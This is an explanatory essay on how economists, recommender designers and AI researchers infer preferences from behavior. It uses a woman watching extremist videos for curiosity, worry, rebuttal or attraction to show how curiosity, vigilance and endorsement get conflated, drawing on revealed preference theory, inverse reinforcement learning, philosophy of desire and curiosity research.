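# Distinguishing curiosity, vigilance and endorsement when inferring preferences from behavior

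## From observed behavior to inferred preference

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists use it to study demand, engineers build it into recommender systems (software that picks which videos, posts or products each user sees), and artificial intelligence researchers use it to give machines goals that nobody has managed to write down by hand. All of them rely on recorded behavior because it is plentiful and cheap to collect, but they need an assumption that connects behavior to wanting. They usually assume that people mostly choose what they prefer. This works well for many purposes, but it works badly when a person attends to something for a reason other than liking it.

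Suppose a woman watches six videos about an extremist group in one week, each to the end. The site's log records only the titles and viewing times, which fit at least four explanations. The group's message may attract her. She may have seen its name in the news and be curious about it. Her brother may have joined, and she may be trying to find out how much danger he is in. Or she may oppose the group and be preparing a rebuttal.

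A recommender that treats the six viewings as liking will recommend more of the group's videos in every case. If she does feel drawn to the group, the prediction is accurate, but she may wish she weren't, and a steady supply of videos could strengthen the attraction. If she was curious, she probably had her answer by the sixth video, and the next thirty are clutter. The result is worse for the sister, who needs to know how people leave such groups and who helps their families. A home page full of recruitment films adds to her fear without helping her, and a chat assistant with the group on its list of her interests might even write about it in a friendly tone. The woman with the rebuttal does want more material, but she wants the group's claims together with the evidence against them. Her case also affects other people, because a system that compares users with similar histories will count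 her among the group's audience, and her viewing then helps to push the same videos to strangers.

### Revealed preference

The classic statement of the idea that choices reveal preferences comes from economics. Economists had long explained what people buy by its utility, or the satisfaction it gives them. In 1938 Paul Samuelson argued that this explanation became circular once economists stopped treating utility as a psychological quantity, and that even the newest theories still carried traces of the concept. He proposed to start from purchases instead and, according to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, aimed to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off. Ten years later he wrote that "the individual guinea-pig, by his market behaviour, reveals his preference pattern", provided that such a consistent pattern exists.

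A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses or does, while a stated preference is one that the person reports when asked. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) states the principle that a consumer who buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable reveals that she prefers the first. Suppose coffee costs $2 a bag and tea costs $1, and a shopper buys four bags of coffee and two of tea for $10. Two bags of coffee and five of tea would have cost $9. Because he could have afforded that basket, his choice reveals a preference for the one with more coffee.

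Suppose a shopper buys a coffee basket for $12 when a tea basket costs $8. Samuelson's weak axiom rules out his buying the tea basket if the two prices later swap, because no fixed preference can account for both purchases. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the test to chains of choices, ruling out a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. Researchers have only a limited number of purchases to go on, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed that such a set satisfies a slightly weaker version of Houthakker's condition exactly when some utility function would have produced those purchases.

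Afriat's theorem guarantees that some function fits a consistent record of choices, but it does not show why the person made them. The woman with the six videos is consistent under all four of her possible motives. Samuelson could accept this because he wanted a theory of demand that made no claims about the mind. It is harder to accept for people who use the method to find out what someone wants, even apart from the philosophical objection that choosing a thing is different from approving of it.

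### Clicks and viewing time in place of ratings

Designers of recommender systems arrived at much the same method for practical reasons. Ratings take effort, so users give few of them. In *Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems* (1998), Oard and Kim asked whether a system could replace ratings with implicit feedback, meaning observations of what users do anyway. They grouped the useful behaviors into examination (opening an item, spending time on it, coming back to it), retention (saving or printing it) and reference (replying to it, forwarding it, quoting it). Two earlier studies of Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, offered some support, finding that people spent longer reading the articles they rated more highly.

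Oard and Kim also separated two steps that later systems often merged: predicting what a user will do with a new item, and inferring from that behavior how much she values it. In an early news filter they describe, the designer predicted how long a user would spend on an article and then simply assumed that more time meant she valued it more.

In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), Hu, Koren and Volinsky built an influential version of the method for television, where they had viewing records but no ratings. They wrote of users that "we can only guess their preferences and true motives", since a viewer may have fallen asleep in front of the set, or a customer may have bought a gift for somebody else. They therefore split each observation into a preference, equal to 1 if the person has watched the show and 0 if she has not, and a confidence in that preference,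 set at 1 + 40r, where r is the number of complete viewings. A show she has never watched gets a preference of 0 with confidence 1, and a show she has watched six times gets a preference of 1 with confidence 241. If the woman's six videos count as separate items, each enters her profile as a preference of 1 with confidence 41.

Hu and colleagues reasoned that a single viewing can have many causes, whereas a recurring one is more likely to reflect the viewer's opinion. This works for accidental viewings, such as falling asleep with the television on, because they are unlikely to keep happening with the same program. But people also return to a program out of worry or to research a rebuttal, and in both cases repetition increases the system's confidence in the wrong conclusion. The scale also can't record such a viewer's dislike, since the lowest preference is 0, the same as for a show she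 has never heard of.

YouTube has changed its measures several times after finding that one of them did not reliably show what viewers valued. In a 2021 post, *On YouTube's Recommendation System*, YouTube described a click as a strong sign of satisfaction, because "you wouldn't click on something you don't want to watch", but said it had learned in 2011 that a click does not mean a person watched the video. Someone looking for footage of a tennis match, for example, may open several clips of fans talking about it before finding the match. YouTube added viewing time to the system in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20 percent. Because people also stay up late watching videos they later regret, YouTube asks some viewers to rate what they watched from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". It also trains a model to predict the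 ratings other viewers would give.

These corrections address misleading titles and regret, but they do less for the woman in the example. According to its current help page, YouTube still relies primarily on watch history to fill the home page, so her six viewings directly affect what it recommends to her. The company also demotes videos that its reviewers class as borderline, whatever their viewing figures, so she would probably see news reports and documentaries about the group more often than the group's own films. That protects her from some of the harm but doesn't show why she watched. Even star ratings are ambiguous here, because a frightened sister may well give five stars to a clear documentary on how the group recruits.

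### The softmax rule and inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring the reward function that would explain what a person does. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each thing she might do or bring about, with higher numbers for what she wants more. The value of an action is the reward it brings at once plus the reward she can expect later as a result. Someone who always took the action with the highest value would be perfectly predictable. Since nobody is, most models use a looser rule, under which better options are more likely but never certain:

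P(action) = exp(β × value of that action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

Under the softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value). *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes β as a measure of how rational the person is. When β is 0, they pick at random, and when β is large, they almost always pick the best option.

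Suppose the woman is choosing between a video about the group, with a value of 2, and one about cooking, with a value of 1. At β = 1, she picks the video about the group with probability exp(2) ÷ (exp(2) + exp(1)), which is 7.39 ÷ 10.11, or 0.73. At β = 3, the probability is 0.95. Only the gap between the values matters, so values of 102 and 101 would give the same results.

This rule gives the probability of each choice under a given reward function. IRL uses it in reverse, to infer the reward function from an observed choice. The analyst calculates how likely that choice would have been under each candidate reward function, then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. Candidates that make the observed choice more likely become more probable, and the others become less probable. Jeon and colleagues show that the same calculation covers a wide range of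 human behavior, from demonstrating a task to switching off a robot.

Suppose the analyst considers two hypotheses, that the woman values videos about the group one point more than cooking videos or one point less. With β at 1, each of her choices has a probability of 0.73 under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second, so each viewing multiplies the odds that she likes the videos by 2.72. Six viewings multiply the odds by about 403. An analyst who started with even odds ends up 99.8 percent sure that she likes the videos, and one who started at 1 percent ends up at 80 percent.

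The arithmetic is correct, but the analyst assumed that liking and disliking were the only possible explanations. A worried sister also has reason to watch because of the value of information, which is how much better a person expects to do by learning something before acting. If she plans to talk to her brother next week, she can do it better once she knows what the group has told him. This motive could explain all six viewings as well as liking does. That ambiguity is one of several limits on recovering rewards from behavior.

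Multiplying the odds six times also treats each viewing as independent evidence. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains where that assumption comes from. Economists derived the softmax formula separately, by assuming that a person always chooses her best option and looks random only because the observer cannot see everything that influences her. To keep the calculations manageable, they usually assume that these unseen influences are independent from one occasion to the next. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive, and it fails here because fear for a brother lasts all week and can affect every viewing.

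The analyst also has to know what else the viewer could have chosen. Jeon and colleagues warn that when the options are implicit, a wrong guess about them can lead to a wrong inference. If the site had filled the viewer's screen with videos about the group, her choice of one would be weak evidence of curiosity, vigilance or endorsement.

Treating curiosity as one more source of randomness also misrepresents it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality is not in itself a model of learning or exploration. It represents a person's failure to get the most reward, so using it to explain why a curious viewer opened an unfamiliar video wrongly treats that choice as a failure.

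IRL is still useful. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. An earlier model of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the paths in a sample held back for testing. Driving suits the method because most people take a road to get somewhere, so their choice of route is usually good evidence of which route they prefer.

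### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) introduced the term "inversion problem" for the general difficulty of inferring the mental state behind a person's behavior, such as a preference or a judgment, when the data do not contain it. In a prediction problem, the goal is instead to determine what the person will do.

Their main example is an imaginary "smart" pantry that observes what its owner eats and orders food to match. It never runs out of milk, and it finds new foods that the owner turns out to enjoy. But the owner cannot resist Doritos, so they have always kept just a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the chips disappear quickly and orders more and more large bags. Its predictions are good, but the owner eats far more Doritos than they want to. The design would be a success if the manufacturer's goal were to increase eating, but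 the manufacturer promised a pantry that would learn its owner's preferences.

Kleinberg et al. compare the designer to a submarine commander who has no windows and must rely on sonar. Sonar measures how long a sound takes to return. To convert that time into a distance, the commander needs to know how fast sound travels in the water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. At 1,500 meters per second, an echo that returns after two seconds comes from an object 1,500 meters away. More echoes would improve the estimate of the return time, but the commander still couldn't calculate a distance without the physics. Interpreting behavioral data requires a similar theory of how mental states produce behavior. People overlook this because the meaning of a click, unlike that of a sonar ping, seems obvious.

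For the same reason, better prediction does not solve the problem. Designers improve a predictor by comparing its forecasts with what users did and reducing the errors. Suppose a predictor correctly gives the woman a 95 percent chance of watching a seventh video. That forecast is equally accurate whether she admires the group or fears it. The data do not record her motive, so a wrong guess about it produces no error for the designers to reduce.

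Kleinberg et al. cite an audit of Facebook that two of them carried out with colleagues. Facebook's Feed ranks posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. The auditors found that for white users in the United States it ranked posts by Black friends lower, and the reverse for Black users, with a similar pattern between Hindus and Muslims in India. The pattern held after they allowed for users' interest in the content, but it did not appear when they asked users how much they wanted to see particular posts. The survey alone is not conclusive, because some people may hesitate to admit a preference for their own group. But Facebook's friend suggestions, where users choose more deliberately, did not show the pattern either, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory version of a recommender. The auditors attribute the bias to Feed having learned from quick, automatic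 reactions that users would not endorse.

Partial solutions exist. Search engines once treated every click as a sign that the searcher preferred that result, until eye-tracking studies confirmed that people click on whatever is near the top of the page. Engineers then corrected for position and got better rankings, without knowing anything else about what searchers had in mind. Kleinberg et al. also suggest surveying a small sample of users to learn how behavior relates to preference, then applying the result to everyone else. They also propose comparing quick behaviors, such as clicking, with slower ones, such as finishing an article or commenting on it. If the two point to different preferences, a designer has reason to suspect that clicks reflect impulse.

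That last test suits the pantry and the Facebook feed, where people act with less thought than they would like. But the worried sister and the woman with the rebuttal are acting deliberately. They watch to the end and take notes, and one of them may leave a long comment. Their quick and slow behaviors agree, so a designer comparing the two would have no reason for suspicion, and one who gave more weight to the slower signals would become even more confident that the women like what they are watching.

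## What it means to endorse a preference

Designers who compare quick clicks with slower behavior are trying to separate what people endorse from what merely attracts them. A person endorses something when, on reflection, they approve of wanting or getting it. The owner of the smart pantry wants Doritos all week but would not endorse eating so many. Philosophers disagree about what this approval consists of, and some economists think researchers can study choices without considering it.

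### Desires about desires

Most later writers start from Harry Frankfurt's essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). Gary Watson reprinted it next to his own reply in *Free Will* (1982). In Frankfurt's terms, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug or watch a film, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. People have many first-order desires at once and act on only a few of them. Frankfurt uses the word "will" only for the ones that move a person all the way to action.

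Wanting to have a desire is different from wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew what their craving was like. The physician wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it, and he may even make sure he can't. Similarly, the sister in the example of the six videos might watch a recruitment film hoping to feel what her brother felt, with no intention of joining. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to govern what one does.

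Frankfurt's best-known illustration describes three addicts with the same physiological condition, all of whom take the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he has a second-order volition that the desire to refrain should determine what he does. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if his craving began to fade, he would take steps to renew it. The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants to be someone who acts on that craving.

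An observer who had only a list of the three men's purchases could not tell them apart. The men would behave differently from one another in other circumstances, for instance if a doctor offered them a cure. An observer can therefore look for evidence of the differences Frankfurt describes, but that evidence often lies in situations the record doesn't cover.

Endorsement in this sense doesn't require deliberation or a struggle. Frankfurt writes that some people are naturally kind when they want to be, without any forethought. So a person can fully endorse the desire behind a quick click, yet wish she didn't have the desire that led her to spend an hour viewing something carefully. Second-order volitions are preferences, and they need not be moral or even sensible. A person may form them on a whim or deceive herself about them.

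### Valuing and desiring

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asked why a second-order desire should count for more than any other. The unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to win, but this want is itself another desire, and adding it to the conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". He might also not care whether his second-order desires win, which would make him a wanton about those desires. A third-order desire would raise the same problem.

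Frankfurt anticipated this regress and answered that a person can end it by identifying decisively with one of his desires. This commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question remains. Watson found the answer arbitrary because it amounts to declaring that the regress ends there. He added that if the commitment gives a desire its standing, the orders of desire don't explain that standing.

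Watson instead distinguishes desiring a thing from valuing it, which means thinking it good. Valuing a thing brings some motivation with it, but a person can also desire something without valuing it at all. His examples are a mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath and a losing squash player who wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Neither sees anything good in acting on the urge, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh. In more ordinary cases, a person does value what she desires, but desires it more strongly than its value to her would justify. The pantry owner's appetite for Doritos is probably of this kind.

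According to Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as making for a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Together with her factual beliefs, they lead to her judgments about what to do, all things considered. He calls the considerations behind those judgments her valuational system, and the considerations that move her to act her motivational system. The two overlap a great deal, because someone who never felt inclined to act on a supposed value would not really hold it. But they can differ, so she can intentionally do something that she doesn't think is worth doing.

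On this view, reflection is mostly about what to do, and only secondarily about desires. A woman deciding how to spend the evening usually considers what is most worth doing rather than comparing her desires. If she decides that it is visiting her brother, her reasons for going are also reasons to hope that her wish to go proves stronger than her wish to stay at home.

Watson's distinction is hard to apply to behavior because it depends on "why the agent wants what he does" rather than on what he wants. A man may want to eat because he is hungry, because he wants to be well nourished or because eating is pleasant, and he may order the same meal in each case. Watson concedes that the distinction will not be easy to draw in behavioral terms.

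A respectable feeling is also easy to mistake for a value. Watson describes a woman brought up to believe that people should never divorce, who still recoils from the idea although she sees no justification for continuing her marriage. Her aversion sounds like a moral judgment, but it comes from her upbringing and conflicts with her own judgment. Appetites, meanwhile, can be among the things people value most. People who enjoy dining would feel a loss if tasteless capsules took away their hunger and fed them just as well. So people don't necessarily endorse a preference for documentaries over one for comedies.

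Whether a person endorses a desire can also depend on when they judge it. Some desires affect a person's judgment only while they last, so someone may sincerely think a thing worthwhile at midnight but disagree the evening before and the morning after. Watson grants that such cases make it hard to identify a person's values.

### Identification and wholeheartedness

Frankfurt returned to the problem in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), where he compared decisive commitment to checking a sum. Someone adds up a column of figures twice and gets the same total. She could go on checking forever, but stopping is not arbitrary once she is confident that another check would give the same answer. Similarly, a person commits herself decisively to a desire when she has no reservations about it and believes that further reflection would not change her mind. Someone undivided in this way is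 wholehearted. She may still feel an opposing desire, but she has no doubt about which desire she sides with.

In an earlier essay, "Identification and Externality", Frankfurt distinguished two kinds of conflict that a single ranking would treat alike. A man who wants to go to a concert and also to see a film can put the concert first, and if it is sold out, he will happily see the film. A man who wants to congratulate an acquaintance but also feels a jealous urge to injure him has rejected the urge altogether, so he won't act on it even if he misses the chance to offer congratulations. A recommender that ranks videos by how likely the woman is to watch them cannot represent a rejected desire, so when it runs out of videos she approves of, it will offer her the ones she is trying to avoid.

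The comparison with arithmetic answers the charge of arbitrariness fairly well, since someone who is confident that more reflection would make no difference has a reason to stop. It gives less reason to think that the result deserves respect. In his introduction to the 1982 collection, Watson discusses Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which the state conditions citizens to like their lives. He points out that these citizens could have second-order volitions that match their desires perfectly, and admits that his own account has the same difficulty.

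This difficulty matters in practice for a system that both infers preferences and influences them. Suppose the woman was at first attracted to the group and disliked that attraction in herself, but thirty recommended films then won her over. She might now endorse the attraction wholeheartedly. Neither Frankfurt's test nor Watson's explains why a designer should give her earlier unease any weight against her present conviction.

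### Commitment and belief

In "Behaviour and the Concept of Preference" (1973), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticized revealed preference for treating choice as the only evidence of what people prefer. He objected that people also learn about their own preferences by thinking and about other people's by talking to them. He used the prisoners' dilemma to show how choice can mislead. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. If both stay silent because they live by a moral code, an observer who inferred their preferences from their silence would overestimate how much each cares about the other's sentence.

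In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. A person acts from sympathy if she helps someone partly because his suffering upsets her, and from commitment if she helps because she thinks the suffering is wrong, even if helping leaves her worse off. Sen concluded that one ranking per person is not enough to represent her welfare, her choices and her ethical judgments. He proposed metarankings, which are rankings of whole preference orderings. A person might rank the ordering she thinks she ought to have above the one she acts on, much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does with individual desires.

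The woman preparing a rebuttal may well be acting from commitment. She might find the group's films tedious but watch them because she thinks somebody has to answer them. She watches deliberately and endorses her choice, but that isn't evidence that she enjoys the films or is better off for watching them.

Daniel Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, went further and argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. People choose according to what they believe about their options as well as what they prefer, so a choice reveals a preference only to someone who already knows the beliefs behind it. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, gives the example of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will probably predict his next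 meal wrongly. Hausman also points to game theory, where players need preferences among outcomes they never get to choose between. Similarly, a voter chooses how to mark her ballot, not who wins, but her preference about who wins explains how she marks it.

What the sister watches also depends on her beliefs. If she learned that her brother had left the group, she would stop watching, though she would still care about the same things. An algorithm tracking her viewing might register this as a change in her tastes.

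Correcting for a person's beliefs still doesn't show which of their preferences they endorse. Hausman defines preferences as total comparative evaluations, meaning rankings based on everything the person finds relevant to the choice. Apart from beliefs and constraints, anything that influences a choice does so through this ranking, and a whim or a craving can affect it as much as a considered judgment can. An accurate ranking for the unwilling addict might put the drug first without showing that he hates taking it.

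### The case for leaving the mind out

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defended the older approach against economists who wanted to use findings from psychology and brain science. They argued that economists and psychologists ask different questions. Economists, in their view, use preferences to organize and predict choices, and because their models don't describe the brain, evidence about the brain cannot refute them. They accepted that psychology may still give economists ideas for models. They also denied that economists should act as therapists who try to improve people's objectives. Standard economists, they argued, take those objectives as given and study how well institutions serve them.

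This position is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict behavior. A company that claims only to forecast clicks is not mistaken about what anyone thinks or wants. But the pantry manufacturer had promised more than a forecast, as does any service that tells users it has learned what they want.

The position also has critics within economics. A 2006 commentary on Econlib granted that a study of cats cannot disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but objected that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making economics and psychology unrelated by definition. In *How mindless is standard economics really?*, Burkhard Schipper replied that economists already use evidence other than choices, and must do so because their theories contain elements that no choice procedure could reveal.

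The philosopher Johanna Thoma accepts that beliefs matter but thinks revealed preference theory can accommodate them if economists describe the options as the person understands them (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020). On this description, Sam chose a spoonful of what Sam took to be avocado, which gives no reason to expect a taste for wasabi. Thoma calls this a limited mentalism because it brings in beliefs but still treats a preference as nothing more than an actual or hypothetical choice between options described in this way.

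Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, adds a positive reason for treating the mind as a black box. People choose out of habit, impulse, obligation and calculation, and researchers have successfully applied decision theory even to rats and pigeons. If a preference is just a pattern of choice, the same theory covers all these kinds of human and animal choice.

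Thoma also doubts that the preferences in economic models describe anything in people's heads. One of her examples is a woman who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To make the two choices consistent, an economist has to write the circumstances into the options, as in "tea on the morning of an important meeting". People rarely form attitudes that detailed. They like coffee, or they want to stay calm. Thoma does not deny that these simpler desires exist or that they explain what the woman drinks. She thinks an analyst should infer them from the pattern of choices instead of assuming the model already contains them.

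Kate Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, addresses another objection, that preferences seemingly cannot explain choices if they are only patterns of choice, because nothing causes itself. She answers that not every explanation has to name a cause, and that a theory can also explain choices by showing that many different ones fit the same pattern.

Beck argues that Thoma's limited mentalism lets in more psychology than she intends. A person believes many things about a cup of tea, and the analyst must decide which to include when describing the option. Thoma includes the features that would change the person's choice. But Beck says those features change the choice because the person's preferences respond to them, so the analyst is already using information about motives. He also thinks a theory of mental states can be as general as hers. If a preference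 is whatever plays a certain causal role in producing choices, an economist can talk about preferences without knowing how the brain produces them.

Beck supposes that an economist observes the coffee drinker only on days without meetings. "She chooses coffee over tea" accurately summarizes the data, but it doesn't correctly describe how she decides, and it will be wrong on the morning of her next meeting.

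Beck's argument is stronger for the six videos. Thoma's method could handle the sister's case if the analyst described each option as "a video that may show how much danger my brother is in". But to write that description, the analyst would already have to know why the sister was watching. The site has only a title and a viewing time, so its description of the option would be the same for all four women.

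### When choices conflict

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, looked for a way to judge what is good for people that keeps faith with their choices even when those choices are inconsistent. They describe a choice situation by the set of available options together with an "ancillary condition", which is a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but that the analyst doesn't count as part of what the person gets. The time of the choice is one example, and the option that takes effect by default is another. They then replace revealed preference with a stricter relation:

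x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available

Suppose a woman is attracted to the group and wishes she weren't. On Monday morning she chooses to spend Saturday night without its videos (x) rather than with them (y), and she installs software to block them. At midnight on Saturday she removes the software and watches until two. She has chosen x over y once and y over x once, so neither x P* y nor y P* x holds, and the theory doesn't rank the two options. If she had kept to her plan and always chosen x, x P* y would hold.

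Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* has no cycles, so it can't rank x above y, y above z and z above x. They also prove that no rule can make more distinctions than P* without overruling some choice. But P* gives no ranking where a person's choices conflict, which is where a designer most needs guidance.

An analyst can set aside some choice situations as unreliable. Bernheim and Rangel mention settings that confuse or manipulate people, and they want objective grounds for excluding a choice, such as evidence that the person misread the situation. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look left and step in front of a car coming from the right, even though they know which side the British drive on, and no one infers that they wanted to be hit.

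This rule would discard the Saturday viewing if a software failure had started the video while she was looking for something else, but not if she knew exactly what she was doing. Bernheim and Rangel describe a standing disagreement about the latter kind of case. Some people trust the earlier choice because the person made it away from the temptation, and others trust the later one because people only appreciate a reward properly in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel write that "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy", and they prefer to keep both choices and accept the ambiguity.

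Pruning every suspect choice from the record would leave in place the six viewings by the worried sister and the woman with the rebuttal. Their choices don't conflict, and they haven't misread anything.

### The charge of paternalism

Economists have another reason to be wary of reflective preferences. If an analyst relies on what people would approve of on reflection instead of what they choose, somebody has to decide which reflections count, and that person's own tastes may influence the decision. Bernheim and Rangel object that economists who separate the utility behind people's choices from their "true" utility must either make paternalistic judgments or find another way to measure well-being.

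Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in "Preference purification and the inner rational agent" (2016) that many behavioral economists picture a rational agent with consistent preferences inside each person, surrounded by psychology that causes mistakes. The economists then try to work out what the inner agent wants. But psychologists have not found such an agent, and if someone picks cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter, there may be no underlying preference to recover.

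That is a serious problem for any method that tries to calculate endorsement from behavior. It is less serious for Frankfurt's and Watson's accounts of endorsement, which concern the person's own attitude rather than what a well-informed observer would recommend. If a user approves of spending her evenings on trashy television, she endorses it, and a designer who replaces it with lectures overrides her. But if she blocks a site on Monday, a designer who helps the block hold on Saturday is acting on her own decision. The designer is still favoring that decision over her later one to visit the site, and she may resent it at the time.

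Relying on clicks still involves this choice. A feed's designer controls the order of the videos, whether the next one starts automatically and how easy it is to leave, all of which are ancillary conditions in Bernheim and Rangel's sense. A company that learns only from what people do at midnight is favoring the choice they made then over the one they made on Monday.

The objection also applies only when someone puts a person's considered view above her impulse. An analyst who concludes that the sister is frightened, or that another viewer is curious, is not overruling either woman. He accepts that they had good reason for choosing to watch, and disputes only the inference that they like the group.

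### Four things a person can endorse

Even when a person plainly endorses something, it may not be obvious what. A viewer's approval can attach to at least four things:

- the claim a video makes
- the video's existence, or its being available to the public
- her own act of watching it
- the site's showing her more of the same

None of these attitudes implies any of the others. A defender of free speech may reject everything a group says and want its films to remain online. A member of the group may agree with all of it and think he wastes too much time on its videos. A student may be glad she watched one and not want to watch another. The table gives a likely set of attitudes for each of the women who might have watched the six videos, though any of a particular woman's attitudes could differ from those listed.

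| Why she watches | The group's claims | The videos' availability | Her own watching | More of the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She feels drawn to the group and wishes she didn't | Half accepts them | Wishes they were harder to find | Disapproves | Does not want it |
| She is curious about a name in the news | Has no settled view | Doesn't mind | Approves | Does not want it once she has her answer |
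| She is worried about her brother | Rejects them | Wants the videos taken down | Approves | Wants help for families instead |
| She is preparing a rebuttal | Rejects them | Wants the public to be able to check them | Approves | Wants it, along with the evidence against it |

The worried sister endorses watching the videos even though she rejects everything in them, because she approves of finding out what her brother has heard and can only do that by listening to people she despises. She might think it the most important thing she did all week. If someone asked her whether the time was well spent, she would honestly say yes, but a designer would be wrong to take her answer as approval of the videos.

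Fear can also keep the sister watching longer than she would approve of. Watson counts fear among the emotions that incline people to act independently of their judgment, and she may play the sixth video at three in the morning even though she knows it will tell her nothing new. She would then endorse the first few viewings and regret the last, although all of them had the same motive and nothing in the log would mark the change.

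The six viewings are most directly evidence about her own watching, and even there they show only that something moved her to watch. A recommender uses them to decide whether to show her more. An assistant that lists the group among her interests may go further and write as if she sympathized with its claims. A public view count includes her in the videos' apparent audience, which other people may take as a sign that the videos deserve their place on the site. The sister would object to all three uses of the record.

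When a woman approves of being shown more videos, "more" can refer to a subject, a point of view or a source. She may want more videos about a group but no more from it. She may also want to choose when she sees them. If she searches for the group's name one evening, with a notebook open and her brother's messages beside her, she has not asked to see its leader on her home page the next morning.

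## Curiosity as attention that seeks an answer

The woman who saw the group's name in the news is glad she watched the videos, but she won't want more once she knows who these people are. Curiosity is attention aimed at filling a gap in one's knowledge, whether or not the answer has a practical use. A week of viewing out of curiosity can look like the start of a lasting taste. Psychologists have a fairly precise account of when people become curious and when they stop, and a designer could use it to help distinguish this woman from someone who likes the group.

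### The information gap

Marvin and Shohamy (2016) recount that William James defined curiosity in 1890 in terms of "an inconsistency or a gap" in knowledge, and that Daniel Berlyne traced it in 1960 to the discomfort of uncertainty. Most later research starts from *The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994). Loewenstein objected that earlier writers had not explained why people seek out a state that is supposed to be unpleasant. He added that they had neglected some of curiosity's obvious features: it is intense, passes quickly, goes with impulsive behavior and tends to disappoint people once they satisfy it.

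Loewenstein proposed that curiosity is a form of deprivation, which people feel when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. People need to know something about a subject before they can notice such a gap, so the same missing fact can bother one person and leave another indifferent. A reader who knows that a group had three founders but can name only two will probably wonder about the third, while someone who has never heard of the group doesn't feel that she is missing anything.

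In reading notes on Loewenstein's essay, Boris Smus describes an experiment in which people uncovered squares in a grid. They were more curious when the squares formed a picture of one animal than when each square hid a different animal, because each piece of the single picture drew attention to the missing ones. In another experiment from the same notes, researchers put children into discussion groups designed to produce either disagreement or consensus. In the disagreement groups, 45 percent of the children gave up recess to watch a film, compared with 18 percent in the consensus groups. The researchers had changed only the discussion beforehand, yet attendance alone would suggest that many more children in the disagreement groups liked the film.

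On Loewenstein's account, curiosity about a question should stop when the person gets the answer, because closing the gap ends the deprivation. A taste for comedy, by contrast, usually lasts beyond any one joke. The disappointment he mentions also means that how strongly someone wants to know something is a poor guide to how glad they will be to have found out. A reader may click at once on a headline that withholds the key fact and wish a minute later that she hadn't. Her click did show curiosity, but remedies for such headlines depend on what readers do afterwards.

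### Answers people cannot use

The standard economic theory of information holds that people look for facts only to the extent that the facts help them make better decisions. This theory explains the worried sister's viewing but not an interest in trivia. Marvin and Shohamy gave people trivia questions and let them choose "know", "wait" or "skip" for each one. People saw the answer only if they chose "wait", and then only after a set delay. Metcalfe et al. (2021) report that people were willing to wait when they were curious, and that they later remembered those answers better.

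Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, combined both kinds of interest in one model, building on a theory that Golman and Loewenstein had published in 2018. They divide the desire for an answer into three parts:

desire for an answer = instrumental value + curiosity + motivated attention

Instrumental value is what an answer contributes to later decisions. Curiosity is the benefit of becoming less uncertain about a question already on one's mind. Motivated attention is the pleasure or pain of dwelling on what one has learned. Investors, for instance, tend to check their portfolios when markets are up but not when they are down.

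In the version of the model Golman and colleagues use, curiosity about a question is the attention a person pays to it multiplied by the uncertainty she expects the answer to remove. They measure uncertainty by entropy, a quantity from information theory that is highest when all possible answers are equally likely. Suppose the woman with the newspaper thinks the group is equally likely to be a religious sect or a political party. Her uncertainty is 1 bit, and a video that settled the matter would remove all of it. If she were already 90 percent sure it was a party, her uncertainty would be only 0.47 bits, and with the same attention she would be about half as curious. Once she knows the answer, no uncertainty remains and this part of her interest falls to zero.

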